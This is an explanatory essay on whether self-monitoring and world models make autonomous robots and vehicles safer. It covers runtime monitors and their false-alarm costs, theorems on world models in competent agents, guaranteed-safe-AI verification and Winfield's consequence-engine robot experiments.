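# Whether self-monitoring and world-modelling make autonomous machines more trustworthy, safer and more resilient to failure

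## What do self-monitoring and world-modelling mean, and what is claimed for them?

A self-monitoring machine measures its own condition, confidence or performance while it operates. A world model is a representation of the machine's surroundings that sensors keep up to date. In the stronger sense, which matters most for safety, it also predicts how those surroundings will change after a given action. Robots, driverless vehicles, aircraft and spacecraft all have some self-monitoring, and many have some kind of world model. Engineers, funding bodies and some philosophers argue that machines with more of both will cause fewer accidents, recover better from faults and deserve more trust.

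Many writers on the subject group self-monitoring and world-modelling under the term "awareness". In its functional sense, awareness is the ability to register, store and use information about oneself, one's surroundings and other agents in pursuit of a goal. A machine can have this ability whether or not it is conscious, so the claim that awareness improves safety does not depend on whether machines can be conscious.

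Starship Technologies makes small wheeled robots that deliver food and parcels along pavements. According to the Science Museum Group's catalogue entry *Starship Technologies Self-Driving Delivery Robot*, a 2017 machine has a battery, cameras, GPS and ultrasonic sensors, and travels at about 6 kilometres an hour in neighbourhoods the company has mapped in advance.

A robot of this kind can measure its own battery charge, which limits how far it can still travel, and the current through each wheel motor. The current rises with the load, so a sudden jump may mean a jammed wheel and a drop may mean a wheel spinning in the air. The navigation software also estimates the error in the robot's calculated position, perhaps ten centimetres on a street with good landmarks and several metres where tall buildings block the satellite signal.

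A robot's surroundings are harder to model than its own state. *How neural networks help delivery robots navigate* (Pärnamaa, 2018), an article from Starship's own blog, describes most of the data from radars, cameras and ultrasonic sensors as low-level information without meaning. A distance reading may show that an object is ten metres away, but not whether it is a lamp post or a child. Neural networks have to label the objects, and tracking software then gives each one a position and a speed.

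These parts work in a cycle. Suppose the controller commands full speed, about 1.7 metres a second. The sensors take readings, and the software combines them into an estimate of the robot's position. It uses that estimate and the motor command to predict that the robot will move 0.8 metres in the next half second. The next readings indicate that it moved only 0.3 metres. The software compares the two figures and triggers a response if the half-metre gap exceeds a threshold that engineers chose beforehand.

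The component that makes such a comparison is called a runtime monitor. It watches a running system and raises an alarm or triggers a response when some condition no longer holds. Often the machine responds by switching to a fallback, which is a simpler or safer behaviour. Our robot might stop at the kerb, or a person might take over. The University of New Mexico's *How do robots know where they're going?*, a page for customers on its campus, states an aim of 99% autonomous operation and adds that a remote human can take control at any time. A driverless car's fallback has to end in a minimal risk condition, usually a safe stop.

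The monitor's performance then depends heavily on the threshold. With a low threshold, the monitor catches small faults but also halts the robot for a patch of wet leaves. The false alarm rate is the share of normal episodes in which a monitor wrongly reports a failure, and a designer can nearly always reduce missed faults by accepting more false alarms.

### From a gauge to a prediction

The techniques differ widely in how much they compute. Esterle and Brown (2020), in *I Think Therefore You Are*, placed them on a scale from simply tracking a system's battery level to modelling the system within its environment, using many kinds of feedback. They illustrated the lower end with the car engine. Early drivers had no warning before an engine overheated. A temperature gauge gave them time to act. Later cars combined temperature, oil pressure and coolant level into one "check engine" light, and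 later still remote diagnosticians could read the detailed data.

A person has to interpret a gauge, whereas fault detection automates the interpretation by comparing expected and actual values, as described above. Diagnosing the fault means also finding its cause. The half-metre gap shows that something is wrong, but the cause could be a motor, a camera or the leaves.

A self-model represents the machine's own body, components or abilities, and software can use it to predict what the machine can do. If a gauge shows one motor at half power, for example, the software might use the self-model to work out that the robot can no longer climb a ten-centimetre kerb. A route planner can then look for streets with dropped kerbs.

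Models at the top of the scale predict the results of actions before the machine takes them. In *Reflective Artificial Intelligence*, Lewis and Sarkadi (2023) borrow the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between creatures that learn only by acting and those that first test a possible action internally. The second kind can work out what would happen if they drove into a concrete wall without doing it. Lewis and Sarkadi add that people may find one another trustworthy partly because they check themselves in this way, and ask whether we could expect the same of machines. The roboticist Alan Winfield has argued that robots with such an internal test would be safer. One practical form is the safety filter, which allows a proposed action if it predicts a safe result and otherwise replaces it.

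A step up does not necessarily make a machine safer, because it adds something that can itself be wrong. A temperature gauge has few ways to fail, but a self-model can be out of date after a collision, and a world model can leave out a cyclist.

Neural networks are also difficult to monitor because on the street nobody supplies the right answer to check the label "lamp post" against. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) sorts monitors that work without that answer into three groups. The first checks whether the machine is inside its operational design domain, the conditions its designers built it for. The second checks whether an input is out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the data the network trained on. The third checks the network's internal values or its output for signs that a particular answer is wrong.

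Their test case was a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The designers specified conditions that included clear daylight, a fully visible runway and a limited range of approach angles and distances. When the team checked an existing training set of 12,212 synthetic images against the geometric limits alone, only about 64% fell within them. The kinds of warning also don't coincide with error. A network may handle an unfamiliar image correctly and fail on a familiar one, so an alarm for unfamiliarity is a reason for caution but doesn't prove a mistake.

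Some monitors instead use the network's confidence scores. This works only if the scores are well calibrated, meaning that they match actual success rates. For example, about 80% of the tasks rated 80% likely to succeed should succeed.

### "Awareness inside"

The broad claim attracted funding in 2021, when the European Innovation Council, a European Union body that funds early-stage technology, invited proposals for machines with awareness through its *EIC Pathfinder challenge* on "Awareness inside". The Council wrote that awareness principles would make complex systems "more resilient, self-developing and human-centric", and suggested that robots, self-driving cars and critical infrastructure could be safer as a result. It also repeated an unattributed argument that people will not accept robots, chatbots or decision aids as "trustable partners" unless they can ascribe some awareness and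 true understanding to them.

Unlike the rest, that last argument concerns trust, which is a person's willingness to rely on a machine. Trustworthiness is whether the machine merits that reliance. People might trust a delivery robot because it has expressive eyes and a friendly voice, even if it runs into people.

The Council required applicants to propose ways to recognise or measure awareness, and to demonstrate its added value in areas such as performance, flexibility, reliability or user experience. Robohub's *Robot know thyself* (2012) recounts how the advisory board of an earlier project, also called Awareness, had already wondered how anyone could measure self-awareness in an artificial system.

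Eight projects won funding. The European Innovation Council's list of winners, *EIC Pathfinder Challenges*, gives recommended contributions of roughly 2.6 to 4.0 million euros each, over three to four years, for five of them: ASTOUND, METATOOL, VALAWAI, SUST(AI)N and EMERGE. *Awareness in robotics* (Della Santina, Hernandez Corbato and colleagues, 2024) sets out the conflicting views of all eight projects.

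ASTOUND, which was building a chatbot, used "awareness" and "artificial consciousness" mostly interchangeably. EMERGE, which worked on swarms and modular soft robots, contrasted awareness directly with consciousness and looked for it in whole groups of very simple machines. SymAware, which dealt with drones and driverless vehicles, used the term to mean a grasp of the current state, other agents' intentions, uncertainty and risk. VALAWAI wanted systems that represent human values and can use them to justify their behaviour. SUST(AI)N hoped to find awareness in a smart building.

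METATOOL, a project whose robots were meant to invent tools, stressed the monitoring of uncertainty. In *Towards a Theory of Awareness*, project members Sanz, Rodríguez and colleagues defined awareness as the "real-time understanding of sensory flows", and self-awareness as that understanding applied to flows from inside the system. They also described the whole subject as pre-scientific, which seems fair.

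The disagreement affects what counts as evidence. If ASTOUND's chatbot holds a more coherent conversation, that is not evidence about how often SymAware's drones collide, although both results could appear under the heading "awareness improves machines".

Della Santina and colleagues listed whether awareness improves robots' performance as an open question. They closed by stating that they all "believe" awareness components could make systems more resilient, adaptable and human-centric, which is very nearly the wording of the call that funded them. Esterle and Brown also believed that machines able to model one another would outperform machines that cannot in fast-changing situations, but they did not test this. Sanz and colleagues gave a reason to expect benefits. They wrote that in many cases autonomous robots fail because of changes in the robot itself, such as software faults, and not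 because of changes in the world. They gave no figures, but if they are right, a machine that monitors only its surroundings will miss much of what goes wrong.

### Awareness as a profile of abilities

In *Just aware enough*, Meertens, Lee and Deroy (2026) try to make awareness measurable. They define it functionally and propose a profile for each machine, rather than a single scale from less to more aware. The profile has five provisional dimensions: spatial awareness, temporal awareness, self-awareness, metacognitive awareness and agentive awareness. Self-awareness, at its simplest, means monitoring one's own physical state. Metacognitive awareness means monitoring one's own processing, including confidence, and agentive awareness means judging which actions are available. Their illustrations include a hypothetical profile for a swarm of delivery robots.

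Each dimension consists of abilities, and a single success is not enough to demonstrate one. To show spatial awareness, for example, a robot must get from A to B reliably, and not by coincidence, across different streets, lighting and obstacles. Evaluators would therefore use a set of tasks adapted to the machine and score its reliability and its performance under disturbance and in new conditions. A thermostat fails the test because it responds to temperature but cannot adapt the response or combine it with other information.

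Meertens and colleagues want the profile to predict how well a machine will perform its tasks. If "aware" means "reliably succeeds across varied conditions", then aware machines perform better by definition and no experiment could show otherwise. To test the claim, researchers would have to check whether a profile measured on one set of tasks predicts performance on another, or switch an ability off and see what the machine loses. Meertens and colleagues point to the second approach. In an earlier warehouse-swarm experiment that they cite, the swarm with the richest information about both box locations and faults was not the most efficient.

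The framework also leaves the tasks and metrics open, so for now it is only a plan for measuring machines. Because it scores behaviour, a machine with sturdy wheels and simple rules could earn a good profile without a self-model. To test whether self-monitoring and world models help, researchers would need to compare machines that differ in those mechanisms.

### Four claims, and what would count as evidence

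"Aware machines are better" bundles together at least four claims, and a given technique might satisfy one and fail the others.

1. Machines with the feature cause fewer harmful events, such as collisions and injuries.
2. They recover better. Resilience is the ability to keep or regain useful function after a fault, damage or surprise.
3. They behave more flexibly, and so cope with tasks and conditions for which nobody specifically prepared them.
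4. They warrant more trust, in that people rely on them more when they are reliable and less when they are not.

For all four, the best evidence is a comparison of the same machine with and without the feature. Comparing two different products doesn't isolate the feature's effect, because the one with elaborate self-monitoring probably also has better sensors, newer software and a more cautious manufacturer. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), a survey, describes how researchers make this comparison in simulation. They replay identical scenarios with and without the monitor, and count the critical errors it prevents and its unnecessary interventions.

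Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, turned this into three measures. Let S be the safety score a system accumulates over the rest of an episode, and M its score for progress on its mission. Then, averaging over situations:

- Safety Gain = S with the monitor − S without it
- Residual Hazard = S with perfect perception − S with the monitor
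- Availability Cost = M without the monitor − M with it

The first two add up to the total hazard of the unmonitored system, so they show how much of that hazard the monitor removes and how much it leaves.

A hypothetical example shows why all three measures are necessary. A delivery robot without a monitor misjudges 20 of 1,000 road crossings. A monitor catches 15 of these, but its false alarm rate is 10%, so it also stops the robot at 98 of the 980 crossings that would have gone well. If each uncaught misjudgement counts as one point of lost safety and each needless stop as one lost crossing, the Safety Gain is 0.015, the Residual Hazard 0.005 and the Availability Cost 0.098. The monitor removes three quarters of the danger, but 98 of its 113 alarms are false, so an operator may well start to ignore it.

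A needless stop can also be dangerous. Suppose that 20 of the 98 needless stops leave the robot standing in the road, and that each is as dangerous as a misjudged crossing. The Safety Gain is now (15 − 20) / 1,000, or −0.005, which means the monitor has made the robot less safe. Guerin and colleagues define the measure so that it can go negative in such cases. They also warn that a result holds only for the tested combination of perception model and operating conditions.

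The later claims need extra controls. In a test of recovery, both versions of the machine must suffer the same damage. It also helps to include a version that tries other movements until one works, since otherwise a recovery due to trial and error or a spare motor may be wrongly attributed to the self-model. A test of flexibility must hold training data and computing power equal. A test of trust must measure both how much people rely on the machine and how often it is right. A questionnaire on which people report more trust in a robot that explains itself measures neither, and if the robot is no more reliable than before, the higher score may mean that people trust it too much.

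Much of the evidence from real roads and flights will never meet this standard, because accident investigators have no matching vehicle without the monitor for comparison. They can still establish that a monitor missed a fault or that its intervention started the accident. One well-documented case like this is enough to refute the claim that such features can only help.

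## Does a capable machine need a model of the world, and does having one make it safe?

Some theorists have argued since 1970 that any machine that copes well enough with its surroundings contains a model of them, whether or not its designers put one there. If they are right, researchers cannot compare capable machines that have a world model with capable machines that lack one. Engineers can only choose between a model they can inspect and one hidden in the machine's behaviour.

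The theorems behind this view differ greatly in what they assume and in what they count as a model. They also concern competence, the ability to achieve goals, which does not guarantee safety because a machine can hurt people while achieving its goals.

### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, studied regulators, meaning anything that acts to keep outcomes steady despite disturbances. Their examples ranged from an airport control tower to a cow's control of its blood temperature. The regulator responds to the system's state S with an action R, and the two together determine an outcome Z. For a delivery robot's speed control, S might be the slope, R the motor power and Z the speed. They counted regulation as successful when the outcome varies as little as possible, as measured by the outcome's entropy, which is zero when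 the same outcome always occurs.

The proof has two steps. Suppose the best regulator sometimes responds to an uphill slope with high power and sometimes with medium power, and that these give different speeds. It could then make the outcomes more uniform by always using the power that leads to the more common speed, so it wouldn't be the best regulator. Every action the best regulator takes on a given slope must therefore lead to the same speed. Since the choice among those actions doesn't affect the speed, the simplest of the best regulators uses just one action for each state, and Conant and Ashby called this assignment of actions to states a model.

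They concluded that anyone designing a regulator now had to make a model. They conceded that some equally successful regulators are not models, but dismissed these as "unnecessarily complex".

This is a very weak notion of a model. A table that reads "uphill, high power; flat, medium power; downhill, low power" satisfies it, but can't be used to predict what comes after the hill. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, point out that the assignment can even give the same action in every state. A robot left switched off in its depot is a perfect regulator by Conant and Ashby's measure, because its outcome never varies. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) adds that the theorem relies on premises that are highly unlikely to hold in real-world settings. For instance, the proof makes the regulator's action depend on the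 true state of the system, but a robot has only its sensor readings.

*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of the theorem that allows for limited sensors. It defines a good regulator as a machine that, from a suitable start, keeps itself and its surroundings within a set of acceptable states indefinitely. An observer can always interpret such a machine as having beliefs about its surroundings and updating them consistently with each sensor reading. However, the beliefs may be trivial. A doorstop has no internal state that could change, but an observer can still interpret it as permanently believing that the door is in an acceptable state. Virgo and colleagues therefore reject the advice that designers should always start by building a model.

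### Cruise control and the internal model principle

Control engineers have a more specific result, the internal model principle, which Francis and Wonham published in 1976. According to *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues, 2025), its central claim is that, under suitable assumptions, a controller that can regulate against a class of disturbances contains a model of whatever produces them, and this model can generate signals that counteract them.

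Cruise control is a simple example. Suppose a 1,500-kilogram car is holding 100 km/h on a flat road when it reaches a 4% slope. Gravity pulls it back with a force of about 600 newtons. If the cruise control adds 300 newtons of drive for each km/h that the car falls below its set speed, the car slows to 98 km/h and stays there. It can't get back to 100 because the extra drive would be zero at that speed.

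Engineers solve this by adding an integrator, a stored number that increases while the car is too slow and decreases while it is too fast. The number stops changing only when the speed error is zero, by which point it has reached 600 newtons, and it stays there until the slope changes. The integrator is a model in the principle's sense because its behaviour matches that of the disturbance, here a constant pull. On a road that steepens at a steady rate, the same controller leaves the car below its set speed by a fixed amount, and engineers need a second integrator to remove the error. For evenly spaced hills, they need an oscillator that rises and falls in time with the hills.

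*The Internal Model Principle*, an Alignment Forum post, explains the reasoning behind a more abstract version. While the error is zero, the controller receives no correcting signal, so its next state depends only on its present one. If it still keeps cancelling the disturbance, its states must be changing in step with those of its surroundings. The post calls the assumptions "pretty strong", and Baltieri and colleagues find one of them hard to motivate.

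The principle requires the controller to model only the disturbance it has to cancel. The cruise controller's model is one number for the slope, and the car could still drive into the lorry ahead.

### What a flexible machine must have learned

Cruise control performs one task. More recent theorems are about what an agent must have learned to cope with many different situations. In this literature, an agent is a system that chooses actions in pursuit of goals.

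*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent that still makes good decisions across a large enough range of changes to its surroundings must have learned an approximate causal model. Such a model represents which variables influence which, and how strongly.

The proof infers the agent's model of the world from its decisions. Suppose software at a depot decides each morning whether to fit a robot with winter tyres, which are worth fitting whenever the chance of ice is above 50%. An experimenter wants to find p, the software's estimate of the natural chance of ice. She tells the software that she will ice the pavement herself on a random fraction q of mornings and leave the rest to the weather. The chance of ice is now q + (1 − q)p. If the software switches to winter tyres when q passes 37.5%, then 0.375 + 0.625p = 0.5, so p is 20%. She can work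 out which other variables affect the ice, such as salt on the pavement, by repeating the test while controlling those variables too.

If the decisions are always optimal, the experimenter can recover the whole causal model of the variables that affect the result in almost all decision problems. If the decisions are slightly worse than optimal, the recovered model has errors proportional to the shortfall and may lack weak causal links. Richens and Everitt also showed the reverse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find nearly optimal decisions.

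These results depend on strong assumptions. The experimenter must know how much the agent values each outcome and what it would decide under every mixture of changes. The agent's decisions must also have no effect on its surroundings, as when it chooses tyres to suit the weather. The theorem doesn't cover driving, because driving changes where the robot is and what other people do.

Richens and colleagues covered actions of that kind a year later. Their agents act repeatedly and pursue goals made up of several sub-goals in order. One example is a maintenance robot that must either carry out a series of repair steps or find an engineer. They describe an agent's ability with two numbers. The goal depth, n, is the largest number of sub-goals the agent can handle. The failure rate, δ, is the largest fraction by which its chance of success falls short of the best possible. If the best possible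 agent would succeed 80% of the time, an agent with a δ of 10% must succeed at least 72% of the time.

Richens and colleagues define a world model as the probability of each next state, given the present state and the action. They extract it by offering the agent a choice between two goals. For example, a delivery robot that will try to climb a kerb 100 times can aim to succeed either at most r times or more than r times, and its first move commits it to one of these goals. A competent robot chooses "more than r" when r is 10 and "at most r" when r is 95. If it switches at about r = 70, its chance of climbing the kerb on each try is about 70%. The experimenter needs no access to the robot's internal workings.

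For a transition whose true probability is P, the error in the extracted estimate satisfies

error ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

| True probability P | Goal depth n | Failure rate δ | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 11 | 10% | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 101 | 10% | 0.075 |
| 0.5 | 101 | 50% | 0.10 |
| 0.01 | 101 | 10% | 0.015 |

Raising the goal depth n from 11 to 101 cuts the largest possible error by about two thirds, while raising the failure rate from 10% to 50% increases it by only a third. An agent that can pursue very long sequences of sub-goals must therefore have learned an accurate model, even if it often fails. Richens and colleagues proved that no such bound on the error is possible for agents that pursue only immediate results. Such an agent can behave perfectly if it has learned which action is best, without any record of the probabilities.

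They also tested the method on simulated agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumption about competence. The average error in the extracted model still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle longer goals. This is encouraging, but a real street has far more than 20 states.

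The theorem also assumes that the environment has a finite number of states and fixed probabilities, that the agent has complete information about its current state, and that every state can be reached from every other. The last condition rules out irreversible events, such as a robot falling into a canal, and therefore many of the worst accidents.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, dropped the requirement of complete information and extended the result to agents that act partly at random. For these agents the failure rate must be below one half, because an agent that tosses a coin between the two kerb goals will achieve at least half the best possible success rate without having learned anything about kerbs. Cifuentes also reduced the number of goals an agent has to be good at, although that number still grows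 exponentially with n.

### The world as its own model

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued the opposite in "Intelligence without representation" (1991). As Richens and colleagues summarise it, he held that the world is its own best model, and that all intelligent behaviour can emerge from a loop of sensing and acting without explicit representations. Such a robot might turn whenever its ultrasonic sensor reads less than half a metre. It has no map to update when builders leave a skip on the pavement. Some damaged robots also recover by trying other movements, without diagnosing the fault.

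Richens and colleagues accept that "model-free" agents, which perform a wide range of tasks without an explicit world model, have largely borne out Brooks's view. Virgo and colleagues likewise note that artificial life researchers have produced many agents that do their tasks with no apparent model. However, there is growing evidence that some model-free systems learn a model implicitly in their internal values.

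The later theorems seem to refute the claim that *all* intelligent behaviour can do without learning how the world works. Within their assumptions, a robot that reliably carries out long and varied sequences of goals must have information about the effects of its actions in its decision rule. But the theorems are compatible with much of Brooks's engineering advice. The 2025 theorem doesn't apply to the robot that turns away from obstacles, because that robot pursues only immediate results. A robot with one fixed delivery round may also be an exception, because it doesn't face the range of goals that the proof requires. And Brooks objected to explicit representations that a machine consults before it acts, whereas Richens and colleagues prove only that the decision rule encodes the probabilities and don't claim that the agent uses them to plan.

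The distinction matters for safety because engineers can test an explicit model against recorded data and use it to check proposed actions. They would have to extract an implicit model before they could test or use it this way, and so far they can do that only for very small environments.

### Safe in the model, unsafe on the street

According to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), a model needs to reproduce only the properties of reality that are relevant to its purpose. A model for delivering parcels quickly could include kerb heights and pavement widths but omit the fact that children run after balls. A robot using it might be very good at its job, but a plan that is safe in the model is safe in reality only as far as the model is right about whatever could cause harm.

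A competent agent's model of the world can still miss rare events. In the last row of the table, the true probability is 1% and the error in the model's estimate can be as large as 1.5 percentage points. An agent can therefore handle goals with 101 sub-goals, at a failure rate of 10%, without having learned that a 1% risk exists. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that such agents need not learn low-probability transitions. Most accidents are rare events, so the theorem may not cover the part of the model that safety depends on.

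Even a low error rate also adds up over time. Suppose a model makes ten predictions a second, and each has an independent 0.1% chance of a serious error. The chance of at least one serious error in 10 seconds is 1 − 0.999^100, or about 9.5%. Over a minute it rises to about 45%. To bring the 10-second figure down to 1%, engineers would have to cut the chance of a serious error in each prediction tenfold, to about 0.01%.

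Real errors are rarely independent. Wet leaves may spoil every braking prediction on one street and none on the next. For the same average error rate, fewer trips then contain an error, but those that do contain many. Small errors can also add up in one direction. If a delivery robot's heading is off by two degrees and it drives for 10 seconds at 1.7 metres a second, it ends up about 60 centimetres to one side of its intended path, possibly off the pavement.

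Brooks's advice helps here, since frequent sensor readings let the robot correct its heading long before the error reaches 60 centimetres. Many engineers combine the two approaches. Their software predicts a few seconds ahead, carries out the first fraction of a second of the plan, then takes new readings and plans again. This stops errors from accumulating, but it doesn't help when a single wrong prediction leaves the robot unable to stop in time.

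Planning can also make a rare error common. Suppose a planner compares 100 routes. The model correctly assigns 99 of them a risk of one in 1,000, but assigns the other a risk of zero because the map leaves out a tram line. A planner that minimises predicted risk will choose that route every time, so the robot takes a dangerous route on every trip even though the model is wrong about only 1% of the routes.

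### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose giving AI systems a quantitative safety guarantee. Their approach needs a world model, a safety specification that defines which effects of the system's actions are acceptable, and a verifier that checks whether the system meets the specification according to the model. The verifier's result might be an upper bound on the probability of a violation. Learned safety filters also rely on predictions, but they usually lack such a guarantee.

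For example, a delivery robot might have to cross a road six metres wide. The specification is that no car may reach the crossing while the robot is on it. The world model includes the assumption that cars travel at no more than 60 km/h. The robot needs about 3.5 seconds to cross, and a car at that speed covers 59 metres in that time. The verifier can therefore prove that the robot can safely set off whenever no car is within 60 metres.

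Now suppose that a car 70 metres away is travelling at 90 km/h. It arrives after 2.8 seconds, when the robot has covered 4.8 of the six metres. The proof is still correct, but its guarantee applies only to streets where nobody drives faster than 60 km/h.

A guarantee can therefore be no stronger than the evidence for its world model. If the verifier proves that the risk of a violation is below one in a million when the model is right, but the model is wrong at one crossing in 1,000, the overall risk could be as high as about one in 1,000, and a better proof would barely change that figure.

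Dalrymple and colleagues want the world model to cover all the potential effects that are relevant to the specification and, where feasible, to overestimate them. It doesn't have to be complete. For example, an engineer could assume that cars travel at up to 120 km/h, which covers nearly every driver. The robot would then need a clear view of 118 metres. If its sensors reach only 80 metres, it can never establish that the road is clear, so it never crosses. This is the same loss of availability as in the earlier example of the monitor, and it may be large wherever people behave unpredictably.

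A runtime monitor is an easier remedy. It could measure the speed of each approaching car and raise an alarm when one exceeds the assumed maximum of 60 km/h. The robot can wait if the alarm comes while it is still on the kerb, but it has no safe place to stop if the alarm comes when it is halfway across. The monitor therefore reduces the robot's dependence on the model but does not remove it.

Another obstacle to proposals of this kind, according to Richens and colleagues, is that model-free agents may become capable faster than people learn to model the agents' complex environments. The researchers suggest that their theorem offers a solution, because engineers could extract a world model from the capable agent itself, and the model would become more accurate as the agent improved. Cifuentes's extension makes this somewhat more plausible for real environments, where no machine has complete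 information.

This reply is promising but incomplete. Nobody has shown that the extraction works at the scale of a city street, and Richens and colleagues list scalable algorithms as future work. The extracted model would also be least reliable about rare events, which a safety guarantee most needs to cover. The error shrinks only gradually as the agent becomes more competent. With a failure rate of 10%, the theorem's error bound for a one-in-1,000 event falls below one in 1,000 only when the agent can handle goals with more than 2,200 sub-goals.

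The specification can also be incomplete. The rule "No car may reach the crossing while the robot is on it" is easy to check, but a robot that obeys it could still block a wheelchair user's path to the dropped kerb. An engineer could add rules about wheelchairs, pushchairs and guide dogs, but a rule that the robot must harm nobody would require a model of everything that can harm a person.

Even so, the method makes engineers write down their assumptions, which other people can then test. Anyone with a radar gun can find out how many drivers on a given street exceed 60 km/h. A neural network's implicit model may contain an equally mistaken assumption about traffic, but its operator might learn of it only after a collision.

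## Do robots that predict the results of their actions cause less harm?

Engineers can give a robot an explicit model, let it check each action against the model, and then switch the check off to see what difference it makes. Researchers in Bristol and Pittsburgh have done this with small wheeled robots and a robot arm.

The Bristol work began with *Robots with Internal Models* (Winfield, 2014), which argued that safe autonomous robots may be impossible without some mechanism for self-awareness. Safety engineers usually try to list every hazard in advance, which is very hard for a robot that works among people. Winfield proposed that the robot should simulate itself and its surroundings to work out the dangers as it operates, even in situations its designers never considered.

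He meant self-awareness in the functional sense. Two years earlier, on Robohub, he had required only that a robot monitor some internal property and react appropriately when it changes. The 2014 design also needs a continuously updated simulation of the robot.

### The consequence engine

Winfield called the mechanism a consequence engine. Tracking software first measures the positions of the robot and the objects near it, and the speed and direction of anything that moves. It passes the positions to a simulator, which contains models of the robot and its surroundings. A copy of the robot's control software drives the simulated robot. The simulator runs one possible action for a fixed time, records where the robot ends up and whether it hits anything, then resets and runs the next.

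An evaluator then sends the list of safe actions to the real controller, which picks the one that best serves the robot's task. The controller can work without the simulator and evaluator, which only limit the actions it may choose.

In Winfield's example, a robot has a wall on its left and a deep hole straight ahead. It has four possible actions.

| Action | Distance moved | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|
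| Ahead left | 5 cm | Hits the wall |
| Ahead | 10 cm | Falls into the hole |
| Ahead right | 20 cm | Safe |
| Stand still | 0 cm | Safe |

The evaluator passes "ahead right" and "stand still" to the controller, which chooses "ahead right" because it brings the robot closer to its destination. If every action looked dangerous, the evaluator could score how dangerous each one is and pass on the least dangerous.

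A distance sensor pointing at the ground would stop the robot at the edge of the hole, so the example doesn't show that the robot needs its internal model to choose the safest action, as Winfield claimed it did. Prediction has a clearer advantage when a robot relying on a sensor would react too late, for example when the robot and a cyclist are heading for the same gap.

He acknowledged several practical obstacles. The internal simulation for the ECCE-Robot, a complex humanoid, ran at about a quarter of real speed on a powerful computer, so looking ten seconds ahead would take 40 seconds for one action and nearly three minutes for four. A cruder simulator is faster, but its predictions may not match what the real robot would do. The robot must also start simulating early enough to finish before it reaches the hazard, and each simulation must cover enough time for the simulated robot to reach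 it.

Winfield wrote that a safety system is "worthless unless it can be formally shown to be safe". He thought engineers might be able to verify parts of the design, because the same inputs always produce the same output, but he accepted that they might never fully validate the whole robot.

Winfield concluded that a robot with the simulator cannot be less safe than the same robot without it, because the simulator only removes actions from the controller's list. If the simulator wrongly rejects a safe action, the robot is more cautious than it needs to be, and if it wrongly accepts an unsafe one, the robot does what it would have done without the simulator.

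This argument does not account for errors that occur together. Suppose the tracking software places the robot too far to the left. In the simulation, "ahead" takes the robot through the gap between the wall and the hole, while "ahead right" takes it into the hole. The evaluator therefore accepts "ahead" and rejects "ahead right", and a robot that would otherwise have turned right drives into the hole. Excess caution can also be dangerous without a second error, as when the delivery robot stops in the middle of a road.

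### The rescue experiments

Winfield, Blum and Liu built a version of the design in the same year for *Towards an ethical robot*. They used small wheeled robots called e-pucks in a 2.2 by 1.8 metre arena with a virtual hole 60 centimetres square. A motion-capture system tracked the robots' positions, and a laptop ran the simulator at about 600 times real speed. This was fast enough to test around 30 actions every half second, simulating ten seconds of each.

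The robot's basic navigation rule would have taken it straight into the hole. With the consequence engine, it drove around the hole in every run.

The team then added a second e-puck to stand in for a person, heading for the hole and unable to detect it. The evaluator now assessed the danger to both. In the team's worked example, the scale runs from 0 for safe to 10 for fatal. If the robot stands still, it scores 0 but the human falls in and scores 10. If it moves into the human's path, each scores 4 for a low-speed collision. A new rule made the robot choose the least dangerous action for the human whenever its choice affected the human's safety. In the experiment, the robot intercepted the "human" in every run, and the second e-puck's obstacle avoidance then turned it away from the hole.

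The robot did much worse when two "humans" headed for the hole from equal distances. Over 33 runs, it saved at least one about 58% of the time and both 9% of the time, so it saved neither in about 14 runs. In one of those, it tried to reach both and was too late for either. Its successes were largely luck, because small differences in starting time and position sometimes made the simulator detect one danger first. Winfield and colleagues could have added a tie-breaking rule, but they left it out because they thought the choice of whom to save should rest on ethical rather than engineering grounds.

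The rescue rule also gives the robot a new way to cause harm, since it deliberately risks hitting someone. Under the example's scores, a collision is justified only if the person has more than a 40% chance of falling in (0.4 × 10 = 4), and that assumes the collision is certain to prevent the fall. The experimental robot didn't estimate this chance. It assumed that the "human" would continue in a straight line, and corrected the prediction twice a second. That worked well when the "human" was an e-puck with a simple controller. On a street, the same robot might run into a pedestrian who had already seen the hole and was about to walk around it.

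### The corridor experiment

Most robots will spend far more time avoiding people than rescuing them. In *Simulation-Based Internal Models for Safer Robots*, Blum, Winfield and Hafner (2018) tested the consequence engine on a small-scale version of collision avoidance. One e-puck had to travel along a two-metre by one-metre corridor while five others moved around like people absorbed in their phones. The simulator classed an action as dangerous if it would bring the e-puck within 22 centimetres of another robot.

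The team ran each of 54 random starting arrangements twice, once with the robot's consequence engine and once without it. Without the engine, the robot drove straight towards the far end and swerved only when its infrared sensors detected something a few centimetres away.

| Average over 54 runs | Reactive robot | Predictive robot |
|---|---|---|
| Share of time with another robot within 22 cm | 25.2% | 2.0% |
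| Time to cross | 19.6 s | 31.6 s |
| Distance travelled | 1.93 m | 2.65 m |

Multiplying the averages suggests that, without prediction, the robot spent about five seconds of each crossing close to another robot, compared with less than one second with prediction. The improvement is therefore not just an effect of the longer crossing. With prediction, the robot took 61% longer to cross and travelled 37% further. The paper's text gives rounder figures of 50% and 30%, which lie between the results for real robots and those for simulated ones.

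These are near approaches, not collisions. According to Blum and colleagues, the reactive robot's swerving also prevented collisions, so the experiment can't show that prediction reduces them.

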